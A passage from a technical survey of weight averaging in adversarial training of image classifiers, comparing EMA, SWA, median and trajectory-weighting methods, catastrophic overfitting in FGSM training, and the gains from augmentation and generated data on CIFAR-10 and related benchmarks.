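The standard deviations of the AutoAttack figures are all below 0.25 points, so chance does not explain the gains.

The gains come with a drop of 1.5 to 3.3 points in clean accuracy. For comparison, when Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 in TRADES, clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points and robust accuracy rose by 5.9. At that rate, the 3 points lost on CIFAR-10 would correspond to a gain of about 3.3 points in robust accuracy, roughly half the gain from averaging. This is only a rough guide, because the rate comes from a different training loss and a weaker attack, but it is a reason to report both accuracies together.

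Training with averaging took about 1% more time and 7% more memory on CIFAR-10. The extra time was 4% on CIFAR-100 and zero on Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use nearly the same network for about the same number of steps, so averaging should add nearly the same percentage to both, and the difference between 1% and 4% is probably ordinary variation in timing.

The measured gain from averaging also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, it is 6.7 points under PGD-10, 7.9 under PGD with 50 steps, and 6.2 under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can even change which method ranks higher. For example, LIET, a single-step method trained with averaging, beats PGD training with averaging by 1.6 points under PGD-10 but loses to it by 0.5 under AutoAttack.

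An unaveraged baseline makes comparisons between methods misleading. On CIFAR-10, fourteen of the nineteen faster methods in the benchmark beat PGD training without averaging by more than a point under AutoAttack, but none beats PGD training with averaging. A paper that added averaging to its own method and compared the result with plain PGD training could therefore claim a large improvement that comes mostly from averaging.

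### What the plain entry leaves out

Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging and label smoothing (factor 0.4) to every method. This cannot be true of the entry meant to show training without averaging, so it is worth checking what differs between that entry and the one with averaging.

The memory figures suggest that the plain entry lacks the average. It uses 0.08 to 0.09 GB less than the entry with averaging on all three data sets, although total memory on Tiny-ImageNet is more than three times as high as on the other two. Leaving out stored weights should save the same amount at any image size, because activations grow with the images and weights do not. The simplest single-step methods also use 1.39 GB on CIFAR-10, the same as PGD training with averaging.

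It is harder to tell whether the plain entry keeps label smoothing, because the paper does not specify this and label smoothing has too little effect on memory use to be detected that way. If the plain entry lacks it, some of the 6.16 points come from label smoothing. Gowal and colleagues tried factors from 0.01 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy changed by no more than about half a point in either direction, with no clear trend. A large contribution is therefore unlikely, although 0.4 is twice the highest factor they tried.

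Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, used the released code to test their own single-step method. They describe the checkpoint it selects as the one with the highest validation accuracy "with or without weight averaging", so an entry with averaging is the better of the raw and averaged networks on the validation images. This should hardly matter for PGD training, since the averaged network is several points ahead. For a method whose averaged network sometimes fails, the rule could hide the failure by selecting the raw weights.

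The benchmark's tables contain only the selected checkpoints, so they do not separate a higher peak from a smaller decline as the example above does. Pan and Yao also released validation curves for every epoch, which Pan used in the later paper. Readers can calculate the best-to-last gap under PGD-10 from those curves.

### The 2020 ablation

Gowal and colleagues had measured a much smaller gain more than five years earlier. They used a wide ResNet with 36 million parameters, PGD training and a staircase schedule, with and without 500,000 additional images that another classifier had labelled. They stopped every run early, using PGD with 40 steps on 1,024 held-out images. These are some of their results on the full test set, under a mixture of attacks that agrees with AutoAttack to within a tenth of a point on the networks where they compared the two:

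| Decay rate τ | Without extra data | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.9875 | 51.45% | 58.33% |
| 0.995 | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| 0.9975 | 52.31% | 58.19% |
| 0.999 | 52.21% | 57.16% |

Gowal and colleagues report that weight averaging adds 1.41 points without extra data and 0.73 with it. The 1.41 figure matches the result for τ = 0.999, but the best setting in their table is 1.51 points above the baseline.

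The result without extra data is more reliable, because the three highest decay rates all gain between 1.3 and 1.5 points, several times the standard deviation between runs. With extra data, only τ = 0.995 does clearly well, and τ = 0.999 loses 1.25 points. Picking the best of nine decay rates by test accuracy favours a lucky run, so 0.73 is probably somewhat too high. The baselines are also means of ten runs, while each averaged entry is whichever of two runs did better on the validation images. This difference accounts for little more than a tenth of a point.

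Clean accuracy did not fall noticeably. It was 84.9% without averaging and 84.6% at τ = 0.999, well within the variation between runs.

Averaging also made early stopping easier. The averaged network stayed near its best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, whereas the raw network peaked briefly after the second drop in the learning rate. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the gain, since early stopping can miss a short peak. If so, even the gain measured between best checkpoints comes partly from this stability.

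### Why about 6 points and about 1 point can both be right

Both groups used held-out images to choose checkpoints and tested them with strong attacks, so neither gain comes from comparing an early-stopped network with an overfitted final one. The learning-rate schedule is the most likely cause of the difference.

Under a staircase schedule, there is a short period just after the learning rate drops when the raw network's weights have settled and overfitting has barely begun. Early stopping selects a checkpoint from this period, so averaging adds little. A one-cycle schedule has no such period because the raw weights fluctuate while the learning rate is high, and by the time it is low enough for them to settle, the network may already be overfitting. Averaging removes much of the fluctuation earlier in the run. This explanation is an inference, but it fits two earlier results. Rice and colleagues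 found that gradual schedules reached lower peaks than schedules with sudden drops. In Wang and Wang's experiments, averaging beat plain PGD training by 1.5 points with a staircase schedule and by 6.9 with a gradual one, close to the two figures here, although they did not report a separate raw baseline for each schedule.

Part of Pan and Yao's 6.7-point gain from averaging may also come from a weak baseline. Their unaveraged ResNet-18 scores 48.4% under PGD-10, even at its selected checkpoint, while Hwang and colleagues measured 53.0% under the same attack for the best checkpoint of a plain ResNet-18. Pan and Yao's averaged network scores 55.1%, about 2 points above that stronger baseline. The two groups used different code and settings, so the 2 points are an estimate, but they are much closer to what Gowal and colleagues found.

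Ordinary tuning can move a baseline by almost as much as averaging does. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.88 points without averaging by raising the batch size from 128 to 512, and lost 0.64 by training for 400 epochs instead of 200.

Checkpoint selection probably explains less. Pan and Yao selected checkpoints with a weaker attack than Gowal and colleagues did, but on a similar number of images, and Rice and colleagues lost only 0.2 points by selecting on 1,000 held-out images instead of the test set. Picking a poor checkpoint from a good run would not lower the average over three seeds by 5 points.

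A test of averaging with a gradual schedule therefore needs one more baseline, plain PGD training with a staircase schedule and early stopping. The averaged model's lead over this baseline is the figure to use when deciding whether to adopt averaging, since it measures the gain for someone who is free to choose either schedule. The lead over the raw weights of the same run measures the gain for someone who has already settled on the gradual schedule.

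## How averaging fails and how the failure shows

Averaging can fail slowly or suddenly. In multi-step training, the averaged network can overfit as the raw one does, but later, and lose several points of robust accuracy over many epochs. In single-step training, the raw network can lose nearly all its robustness within one epoch, and the averaged network often loses its robustness too, some epochs later.

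### How the average fills with overfitted weights

An EMA gradually replaces its good early weights with newer ones. For example, Rebuffi and colleagues lower the learning rate two-thirds of the way through training. The remaining 133 epochs are 13 times as long as their EMA's memory, so the final average contains almost nothing from before the learning rate dropped. If the raw network has been overfitting since then, the average is made up almost entirely of overfitted weights.

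The overfitting comes from the raw weights, not the averaging. When data augmentation prevented the raw network from declining, the averaged network kept improving until the end of training.

An equal average keeps its early snapshots, which helps only if they are good. In an SVHN example from *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), an SWA average begun after the first learning-rate drop scored 40.2% under AutoAttack, while plain PGD training with early stopping scored 45.7%. Judging by the paper's CIFAR-10 figures, the SWA result comes from the end of training, so stopping that run early might have narrowed the gap.

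Plotting the robust accuracy of both networks after every epoch, on the same held-out images, reveals the decline. Once the raw network's accuracy has turned down for good, the averaged network's will probably follow. There is usually time to stop early, since the averaged network's peak lasted about 25 epochs in the runs of Gowal and colleagues. A decay rate closer to 1 postpones the decline but also keeps more of the older, less trained weights. Gentler learning-rate schedules are unlikely to protect the average for long, because the raw network still overfits under them.

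### Changing how the weights combine

In *MEAT*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) replace the mean with a median. They save checkpoints from halfway through training onward and take the median of each weight across them. Suppose a weight has the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.60 in five checkpoints. The mean is 0.21, well above the first four values, and the median is 0.12. Hu and colleagues argue that overfitting gives some weights abnormal values, and they use the median to discard these values because a mean would only dilute them.

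Taking the median of each weight across checkpoints works only while abnormal values are a minority. Once more than half of the checkpoints have overfitted, the median can come from one of them. If a weight drifts steadily in one direction, the mean and the median of evenly spaced checkpoints both equal its value at the midpoint, so the median has no advantage. The median also needs far more storage than the mean, because a program cannot update it from its previous value and has to keep every checkpoint.

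Hu and colleagues trained a large Wide ResNet, WRN-34-10, for 120 epochs and measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10, best and last | Gap (points) | CIFAR-100, best and last | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 45.62%, 41.99% | 3.63 | 22.48%, 16.98% | 5.50 |
| Ordinary weight averaging | 52.79%, 49.88% | 2.91 | 28.83%, 25.19% | 3.64 |
| SEAT | 54.82%, 47.95% | 6.87 | 29.70%, 22.08% | 7.62 |
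| MEAT (median) | 55.20%, 54.26% | 0.94 | 30.64%, 27.42% | 3.22 |

On CIFAR-10, the median nearly removes the decline, but its best checkpoint is only 0.4 points above SEAT's. On CIFAR-100, the median still loses 3.2 points, almost as much as ordinary averaging. The result also depends on the training loss. When Hu and colleagues added the median to TRADES, the best-to-last gap under 20-step PGD shrank from 2.29 points to 0.13, but with MART it shrank only from 4.46 to 2.97.

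SEAT declines the most, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to its EMA favouring recent weights, while ordinary averaging treats all checkpoints equally. Their explanation fits how the two averages are calculated, but they also print the EMA formula for their ordinary average, so it is not certain which kind they compared. Their plain training baseline is also weak. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports 51.77% for early-stopped PGD training on the same architecture. Using that figure would cut the median's lead over plain training from 9.6 points to 3.4.

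The method in that paper, weighted optimisation trajectories (WOT), learns how much of each recent movement to keep. From epoch 100 of 200, it saves the weights every 400 steps. After four intervals, or about four epochs, it has a starting point w and four displacements, Δ₁ to Δ₄. It then builds new weights,

w + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + α₃Δ₃ + α₄Δ₄

and training continues from there. With every α at 1, the result is the latest raw weights. With every α at 0, it is the starting point. An equal average of the four later snapshots corresponds to α values of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. SWA fixes these coefficients in advance, whereas WOT learns them, within the range 0 to 1, by attacking held-out images and lowering the loss on them. A second version, WOT-B, learns separate coefficients for each block of layers. These are its CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack:

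| Network | Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant | Plain PGD training | 48.02% | 42.48% |
| ResNet-18 variant | SWA | 48.93% | 48.61% |
| ResNet-18 variant | WOT-B | 48.90% | 48.96% |
| WRN-34-10 | Plain PGD training | 51.77% | 46.78% |
| WRN-34-10 | SWA | 53.38% | 52.25% |
| WRN-34-10 | WOT-B | 52.23% | 53.89% |

The last checkpoint can beat the "best" one because the best one was selected using PGD-10 on validation images. WOT-B's advantage over SWA is that it does not need early stopping. Its final network is no better than SWA's best checkpoint on the smaller architecture and half a point better on the larger one.

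WOT's coefficients must be fitted on held-out images. When they were fitted on training images, the smaller network's accuracy fell to 41.0%, below that of the final plain network. Choosing checkpoints requires a second held-out set, because the coefficients have already been fitted to the first. Late in training, the average α became so small that the weights hardly moved, which makes WOT behave much like automatic early stopping.

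Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, get a similar effect with a fixed formula. Their method, PIAT, updates an average at the end of each epoch n and starts the next epoch from it:

θ′ ← λ·θ′ + (1 − λ)·θ, with λ = (n + 1) / (n + 10)

Since each epoch starts from the old average, the update keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the distance the weights moved during the epoch. That fraction is 82% after the first epoch, 45% after the tenth, 13% after the sixtieth and 7% after the 120th and last. In an experiment with fixed λ, small values worked better early in training but allowed overfitting later, while large values prevented overfitting but slowed early progress.

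With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PIAT scored 48.8% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 48.0% at the end of training. Plain PGD training scored 46.3% and 41.4%. These PIAT runs also used a loss term that penalises differences between the clean and attacked logits after scaling both to the same length. Liu and colleagues tested PIAT without this term on a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 4.0 points under PGD with 20 steps but only from 47.8% to 48.4% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gain was much more convincing on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 24.0% to 29.5%.

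Liu and colleagues do not report results for plain PGD training with an ordinary running average, so they do not show whether feeding the average back into training is better than keeping it separate. Until someone makes that comparison, an ordinary average with early stopping is the sensible first choice. The median and WOT are mainly useful when early stopping is impractical.

### Collapse in single-step training

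Single-step training usually relies on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every colour value by the full limit:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇L( f(x; θ), y ) )

In the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao measured 1,996 seconds for FGSM training on CIFAR-10, less than a third of the time for PGD training. However, FGSM training risks catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports that when this happens, robustness to multi-step attacks collapses while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly.

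*Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) reports that the share of attacked training images that fool the network falls sharply when the collapse begins. Starting FGSM from a random point delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Training with two-step PGD avoided it throughout the run.

Pan looked at the event much more closely, using the paired raw and averaged checkpoints from FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 in three seeds. These are the measurements on either side of it:

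| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Raw weights, clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Raw weights, cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| EMA, PGD-10 accuracy | 44–46% | 44–46% |

The cosine is 1 when both attacks change the image in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. If it falls to zero, the single gradient no longer points towards the changes that would fool the network, which is called gradient masking. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so masking can only happen if the gradient's direction is misleading or the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

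From then on, the network effectively trains on clean images, so clean accuracy rises. Accuracy under weak attacks is also misleading. In Pan's run, it rose to 86% under three-step PGD, while ten-step PGD broke the network.

Logging once per epoch is too infrequent to predict a collapse reliably. With measurements every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Of the images the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images on which the correct class had only a small lead over the others. Less frequent checks can still identify a collapse after it happens. Pan counts a collapse when validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls by more than 30 points in an epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

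Pan explains the collapse by where the weights move. Along a straight line from the EMA to the collapsed raw weights, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Most of that loss in accuracy came after 60% to 80% of the distance. Minimising the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger pattern, with the training perturbations acting as the trigger. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could learn to recognise FGSM perturbations through weight changes that barely affect the training loss.

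### How long the average survives

The EMA can collapse many epochs after the raw weights do. Pan found 11 collapses among the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs. In 4 of them, the EMA collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the raw weights, and in the other 7 it did not collapse before training ended. On CIFAR-100, however, the EMA collapsed in all 9 recoverable runs, 1 to 29 epochs after the raw weights.

Two papers from 2023 also found that an ordinary EMA does not prevent the collapse. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, FGSM training with a random start and an EMA of τ = 0.999 reached 45.2% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 0% at the end. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* also reports 0% for the final EMA. The collapsed networks have the same clean accuracies in both papers, so the two results probably come from the same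 runs and should count as one piece of evidence.

Both papers protect the average by tracking the ratio of accuracy on the attacked batch to accuracy on the clean batch. A ratio near 1 means that the training attack has stopped working, so the current raw weights should not enter the average. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* skips the update to the average when the ratio exceeds a threshold (0.82 worked best), and its final network scored 46.5%. The other paper raises the decay rate when the ratio exceeds the threshold and reached 46.6%, about 1.4 points more than the best checkpoint of the ordinary EMA.

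Both formulas cause problems if implemented as printed. The first shrinks the average towards zero at every skipped step, and the second gives a decay rate above 1 once the ratio exceeds the threshold by about 0.1%. Leaving the average unchanged whenever the ratio is above the threshold avoids both problems.

### Whether averaging cancels the drift

Pan argues that the EMA survives because averaging cancels the movement that destroys robustness. The argument has three propositions, which Pan states informally:

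1. If moving in some direction hardly changes the training loss, the optimiser exerts almost no force along it. The weights then drift in that direction because of the noise in the gradients.
2. If the displacement is stationary, with no persistent bias, the mean square of its running average after T steps is of order σ²/T, while that of the raw displacement grows as σ²T.
3. Replacing the raw weights with their average therefore removes the drift and restores robustness, with little effect on the training loss.

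The second proposition combines two incompatible kinds of movement. A stationary displacement fluctuates around a fixed point, so averaging cancels most of it, but the raw displacement does not grow with T. Growth as σ²T means a random walk, where each step adds to the earlier ones. The first proposition also implies a random walk, because nothing pulls the weights back toward a fixed point.

Averaging does much less to a random walk. Let the displacement after t steps be v = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ, where the steps are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². An equal average over all T steps includes the first step in every snapshot and the last step in only one. Its variance is

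σ² · ( 1² + 2² + … + T² ) / T² ≈ σ²T / 3

A full-run average thus keeps a third of the variance, or 58% of the typical distance, and its variance still grows with T.

An EMA keeps even more of the variance once the run is long. It follows the random walk with a delay, so if its memory is M = 1/(1 − τ) steps, the variance of its distance from the raw weights levels off at about σ²M/2 while the raw weights keep drifting. After T steps, with T much larger than M, the variance of the EMA is about σ²(T − 1.5M). With Pan's memory of 2,000 steps, the EMA keeps 85% of the raw variance after 20,000 steps, or about 50 epochs.

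Most of the data fit this delay better than cancellation. Weights from the 100 batches of the collapse make up only 5% of the EMA, so the EMA would remain robust even if averaging cancelled nothing. Pan's straight-line experiment also gives a rough forecast of the delay. If the raw weights moved to a collapsed position and stayed there, the EMA would cover 60% to 80% of the distance in about 5 to 8 epochs. The observed delays of 1 to 29 epochs are of the right order of magnitude, given that the raw weights keep moving.

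Pan's detailed measurements cannot support the second proposition because they come from plain FGSM training, where, according to Pan, the drift has a persistent bias that also shifts the EMA.

The seven CIFAR-10 runs in which the EMA never collapsed are the best evidence for cancellation. A delay could also explain them if the raw weights collapsed near the end of training or later recovered, but not if the EMA stayed robust for 15 epochs or more after a lasting collapse, because by then only about 5% of it would come from weights from before the collapse. The benchmark's released validation curves could show which happened. Repeating the runs with a different decay rate would be another test, since doubling the EMA's memory should roughly double the delay if the EMA is only lagging.

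### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy does not need cancellation. It only needs the average to be healthy when the reset happens, and a delay of a few epochs is enough for that. After each epoch, the program does the following:

1. Measure the raw network's PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images.
2. Subtract it from the best value so far in the run.
3. If the difference is more than 8 points, copy the EMA into the raw weights and continue training.

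The program waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five resets per run. Pan set the threshold at 8 points because healthy runs never fell more than 6.5 points below their best in 600 epochs, while the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse was at least 9.6 points below.

The underlying method uses single-step training with two extra penalties on the difference between clean and attacked logits. Pan designed it so that the average would stay robust. Without resets, it scored about 50.7% under AutoAttack in two CIFAR-10 seeds and collapsed to about 7.5% in the other two. Early stopping did not help in those two because the collapsed networks' PGD-10 scores were misleading, so it selected the wrong checkpoints. With resets, none of the four seeds collapsed, and the mean was 50.45%. PGD training with averaging scores 50.49% but takes about two hours instead of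 one.

This evidence for the reset is weaker than it looks, because only one of the four protected seeds triggered it. Another seed that had collapsed without protection reached 50.4% with protection, even though no reset took place. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run can change which seeds collapse, because it changes the random numbers. The method also beat the other fast methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 27.15% and 20.47%, but those runs had no resets either, so the improvement came from the training loss.

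The controls on CIFAR-10 say more about the reset itself:

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reset at 8 points, in the seed that triggered it | 50.61% |
| Reset at 10 points, same seed, one epoch later | 7.94% |
| Reset at epoch 18, whatever the accuracy | 49.99% |
| Weak, repeated pull towards the EMA | 50.1–50.5% in four seeds, 7.14% in a fifth |
| Pull 2.5 times as strong | 8.15% |
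| Plain FGSM training with resets | 38.34% |
| Plain FGSM training with a repeated pull | 0.00% |

The reset at a fixed epoch shows that restoring the average rescues the run, whatever triggers the reset. Using a fixed epoch is impractical, however, because it requires knowing when the collapse will come. The late reset failed because the average already included too many damaged weights, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that averaging cancels the damage. A strong pull towards the EMA also ruins training, according to Pan because it holds back useful learning along with the harmful drift. Resetting fails with plain FGSM, so it is not a general cure.

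Setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high. At 5 points, all four seeds still scored between 50.4% and 50.7%. A 3-point threshold caused unnecessary resets, but the three seeds tested still scored between 49.9% and 50.5%. At 12 points, one of two seeds collapsed. No threshold helps if validation accuracy stays high during the collapse, as it did in one of Pan's unprotected runs.

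### Telling the failures apart

Several of these failures look alike in a log that records only one network or one attack. The checks below need both sets of weights and at least one attack stronger than the one used in training.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The averaged network is at chance level (10% on CIFAR-10) while the raw network is normal | Stale batch normalisation statistics | Recompute the statistics with the averaged weights and test again |
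| The averaged network is poor early in the run, or dips after a learning-rate drop, then improves | Old weights still in the average | Calculate their remaining share, τ raised to the number of steps since the start or the drop |
| The averaged network slowly loses robust accuracy after the raw network has begun to decline | The average is filling with overfitted weights | Compare it with its own earlier checkpoints on held-out images, and keep the best |
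| Raw accuracy under PGD-10 falls by tens of points in an epoch while FGSM and clean accuracy hold or rise | Catastrophic overfitting | Run PGD with 50 steps on both networks, and save the averaged one at once if it is still robust |
| The training attack almost never fools the network | Gradient masking | Compare the FGSM and PGD directions; a cosine near 0 confirms it |
| Accuracy is high under PGD-10 but much lower under AutoAttack | Gradient masking that PGD-10 misses | Rerun PGD with more steps and restarts, and reject the checkpoint if AutoAttack still breaks it |
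| Validation accuracy is high, but test accuracy under the same attack is far lower | Overfitting to the validation images, or a leak into training | Check the data split and test on images that played no part in training or selection |

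## Combining averaging with augmentation and extra data

A recipe that keeps the raw network from overfitting also helps prevent the averaged network from overfitting. The record results on CIFAR-10 since 2020 come largely from recipes that combine an EMA with other changes: first larger networks, then stronger data augmentation, then millions of generated images.

### The 2020 recipe

For their 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks and then combined the changes that had helped: TRADES, an EMA, a larger network and the Swish activation function. An activation function is the nonlinear step applied to a layer's outputs. The usual one, ReLU, returns max(0, x), which has a sharp corner at zero. Swish, also called SiLU, returns x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth curve of similar shape. Their largest network was a WRN-70-16, a Wide ResNet with 70 layers, a width multiplier of 16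 and 267 million parameters. The 36-million-parameter network from their averaging ablation was a WRN-28-10.

They trained one version on CIFAR-10 alone, with a learning rate that fell in steps. The other version also used images from 80 Million Tiny Images that a classifier had labelled, with three original images for every seven extra ones in each batch and a learning rate that decayed along a cosine curve. Under AutoAttack, the first version reached 57.20% accuracy and the second 65.88%, compared with previous records of 53.74% and 59.53%. Much of the second version's lead came from its larger network, since the lead shrinks from 6.35 points to 3.27 with a network as large as the previous record holder's.

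When each change was tested separately on the WRN-28-10 without extra data, TRADES added 1.1 points, Swish 0.6, a larger batch 0.9, the largest network in that comparison 2.4, and averaging 1.4. These gains add up to 6.4 points, and the combined recipe beat the plain baseline by 6.3. Averaging added less when Rebuffi and colleagues later tested it on a WRN-28-10 that already had TRADES and Swish, raising robust accuracy from 53.66% to 54.44%. This gain of about 0.8 points is a better guide than the earlier 1.4 to what averaging adds within the combined recipe.

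### Stronger augmentation

Data augmentation randomly alters the training images so that the network rarely trains on the same one twice. Stronger kinds had seemed useless in adversarial training when tested without weight averaging. Rice and colleagues found none that beat early stopping, and in the 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, RandAugment, which applies a random series of distortions, cut robust accuracy from 50.8% to 47.4%.

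Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that averaging would change the result. They hypothesized that it helps most when successive checkpoints stay equally robust. They based this on runs with 500,000 extra images, in which the unaveraged network did not overfit and averaging still raised robust accuracy. Augmentation let them test the hypothesis without extra data, because some kinds prevent robust accuracy from declining during training and others do not.

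Their baseline, Pad & Crop, adds a 4-pixel border to an image and cuts out a random square of the original size. They compared it with three stronger methods, training a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs on a staircase schedule. The percentages come from the same mixture of attacks as in the 2020 ablation. The comparisons of raw networks that are given without figures come from 40-step PGD.

| Augmentation | Change to the image | Raw accuracy after the learning-rate drop | Best raw network | Averaged network |
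|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad & Crop | Shifts it by up to 4 pixels | Falls | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| MixUp | Blends it with another image | Holds | Worst of the four | About 55.5% |
| Cutout | Blanks out a square | Falls | Level with Pad & Crop | Between MixUp and CutMix |
| CutMix | Replaces a rectangular patch with part of another image | Holds | Level with Pad & Crop | 57.5% |

The clearest test is MixUp, whose best raw network is worse than that of Pad & Crop but whose averaged network is better. Pad & Crop and Cutout, the two methods whose raw networks overfit, gain the least from averaging.

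CutMix gives the best averaged network, and an ensemble experiment in the same paper makes it possible to estimate how much averaging contributed. Combining the predictions of two CutMix networks gave 56.35%, 3.82 points more than a single network. The single network therefore scored about 52.5%, so it was presumably unaveraged. If so, averaging added about 5 points with CutMix, compared with 0.8 with Pad & Crop.

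The result without augmentation does not fit the hypothesis. Averaging raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points, from 42.27% to 49.74%. This is a larger gain than with CutMix, even though a network that sees the same 50,000 unaltered images in every epoch should overfit more. Averaging can therefore help a lot both when checkpoints are steady and when the raw network never reaches a good peak, as seems to have happened in Pan and Yao's runs with a gradual learning-rate schedule.

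Besides being steady, the checkpoints must differ, because averaging identical ones would change nothing. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore compared three raw snapshots from one CutMix run. Their total robust accuracy was about the same, but of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed on an average of 888 that the other two got right. So equally accurate checkpoints can fail on different images, which averaging would need if it works like an ensemble. This comparison doesn't show that CutMix checkpoints differ more than others, but the ensembles offer some evidence that they do, since combining two networks gained 3.8 points with CutMix and only 1.3 with Pad & Crop. The Pad & Crop gain would be 2.0 if the comparison used the unaveraged network, as the CutMix comparison apparently did.

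The best decay rate also depends on overfitting. Robust accuracy kept rising as τ approached 1 with CutMix, but peaked at τ = 0.9925 with Pad & Crop. At a batch size of 512, that peak corresponds to a memory of 133 steps, or 1.4 epochs. The best setting in the 2020 ablation without extra data, τ = 0.9975 at a batch size of 128, gives a memory of 1.0 epochs, so the two studies agree closely once the rates are converted to epochs. The 0.8-point gain with Pad & Crop was measured at τ = 0.999 rather than 0.9925, so it is probably less than averaging can achieve there.

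### How far the augmentation result extends

With CutMix and weight averaging, a WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.9 points above the 2020 recipe with the same architecture and no extra data. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 85.3% to 87.3%. Robust accuracy rose by at least 2.9 points on every Wide ResNet that Rebuffi and colleagues tried. On a ResNet-18, it rose by 1.8 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points, so small networks benefit less.

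On other data sets, CutMix added 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 with the large network, 2.0 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.5 on SVHN. SVHN's house-number photographs often contain several digits, which makes them a poor fit for a method that pastes in parts of other images. All these comparisons use weight averaging both with and without CutMix, so they measure what CutMix adds to an averaged network.

Three details matter for anyone who wants to reproduce the result:

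- The augmentation has to come before the attack. Pasting in a patch afterwards destroys part of the perturbation and leaves the network with a weaker attack to learn from.
- Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide in an image of 32 by 32. MixUp worked best when it changed the image little.
- Distortions that damage fine detail or colour can be harmful. Inverting the colours cost 5 to 7 points relative to the median distortion. Without inversion and two other harmful operations, RandAugment reached 56.5%, and together with CutMix it reached 58.1%.

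Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust networks depend on low-level features, such as edges and textures, which blending destroys but patching preserves within each patch. The damage from inversion and posterisation is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not measure the features directly.

Augmentation and extra data also use the same network capacity, so combining them can hurt a smaller network. With 500,000 extra training images, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised that of the much larger WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%.

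### Generated images

Extra photographs are not always available, and the Tiny Images collection is no longer distributed because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced them with synthetic images. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original training images.
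2. Draw new images from the generative model and label them with the classifier.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

The best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set. With a million of its images, a WRN-28-10 improved from 54.44% to 60.73%, and a WRN-70-16 reached 63.58%. With 100 million images and 2,000 epochs, the larger network reached 66.10%, slightly more than the 2020 recipe had achieved with real photographs. Other generators helped less. Images from BigGAN, an older type of generator, gave 55.99%, and classifiers trained only on them overfitted.

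An earlier preprint, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), combined generated images with augmentation and reached 64.20% with a WRN-70-16. That is 0.6 points more than with generated images alone, but the run apparently lasted 800 epochs instead of 400, so the extra training may account for the difference.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training pipeline but switched to a newer diffusion model. With a million generated images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% robust accuracy. With 50 million, a WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. CutMix no longer helped and lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy to 62.81%. That loss of about 0.5 points is larger than the standard deviation of 0.12 across five baseline runs.

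Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images. Their networks use weight averaging throughout, so the results show how well averaging copes with overfitting when data are scarce. These are AutoAttack accuracies for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Best-to-last gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
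| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

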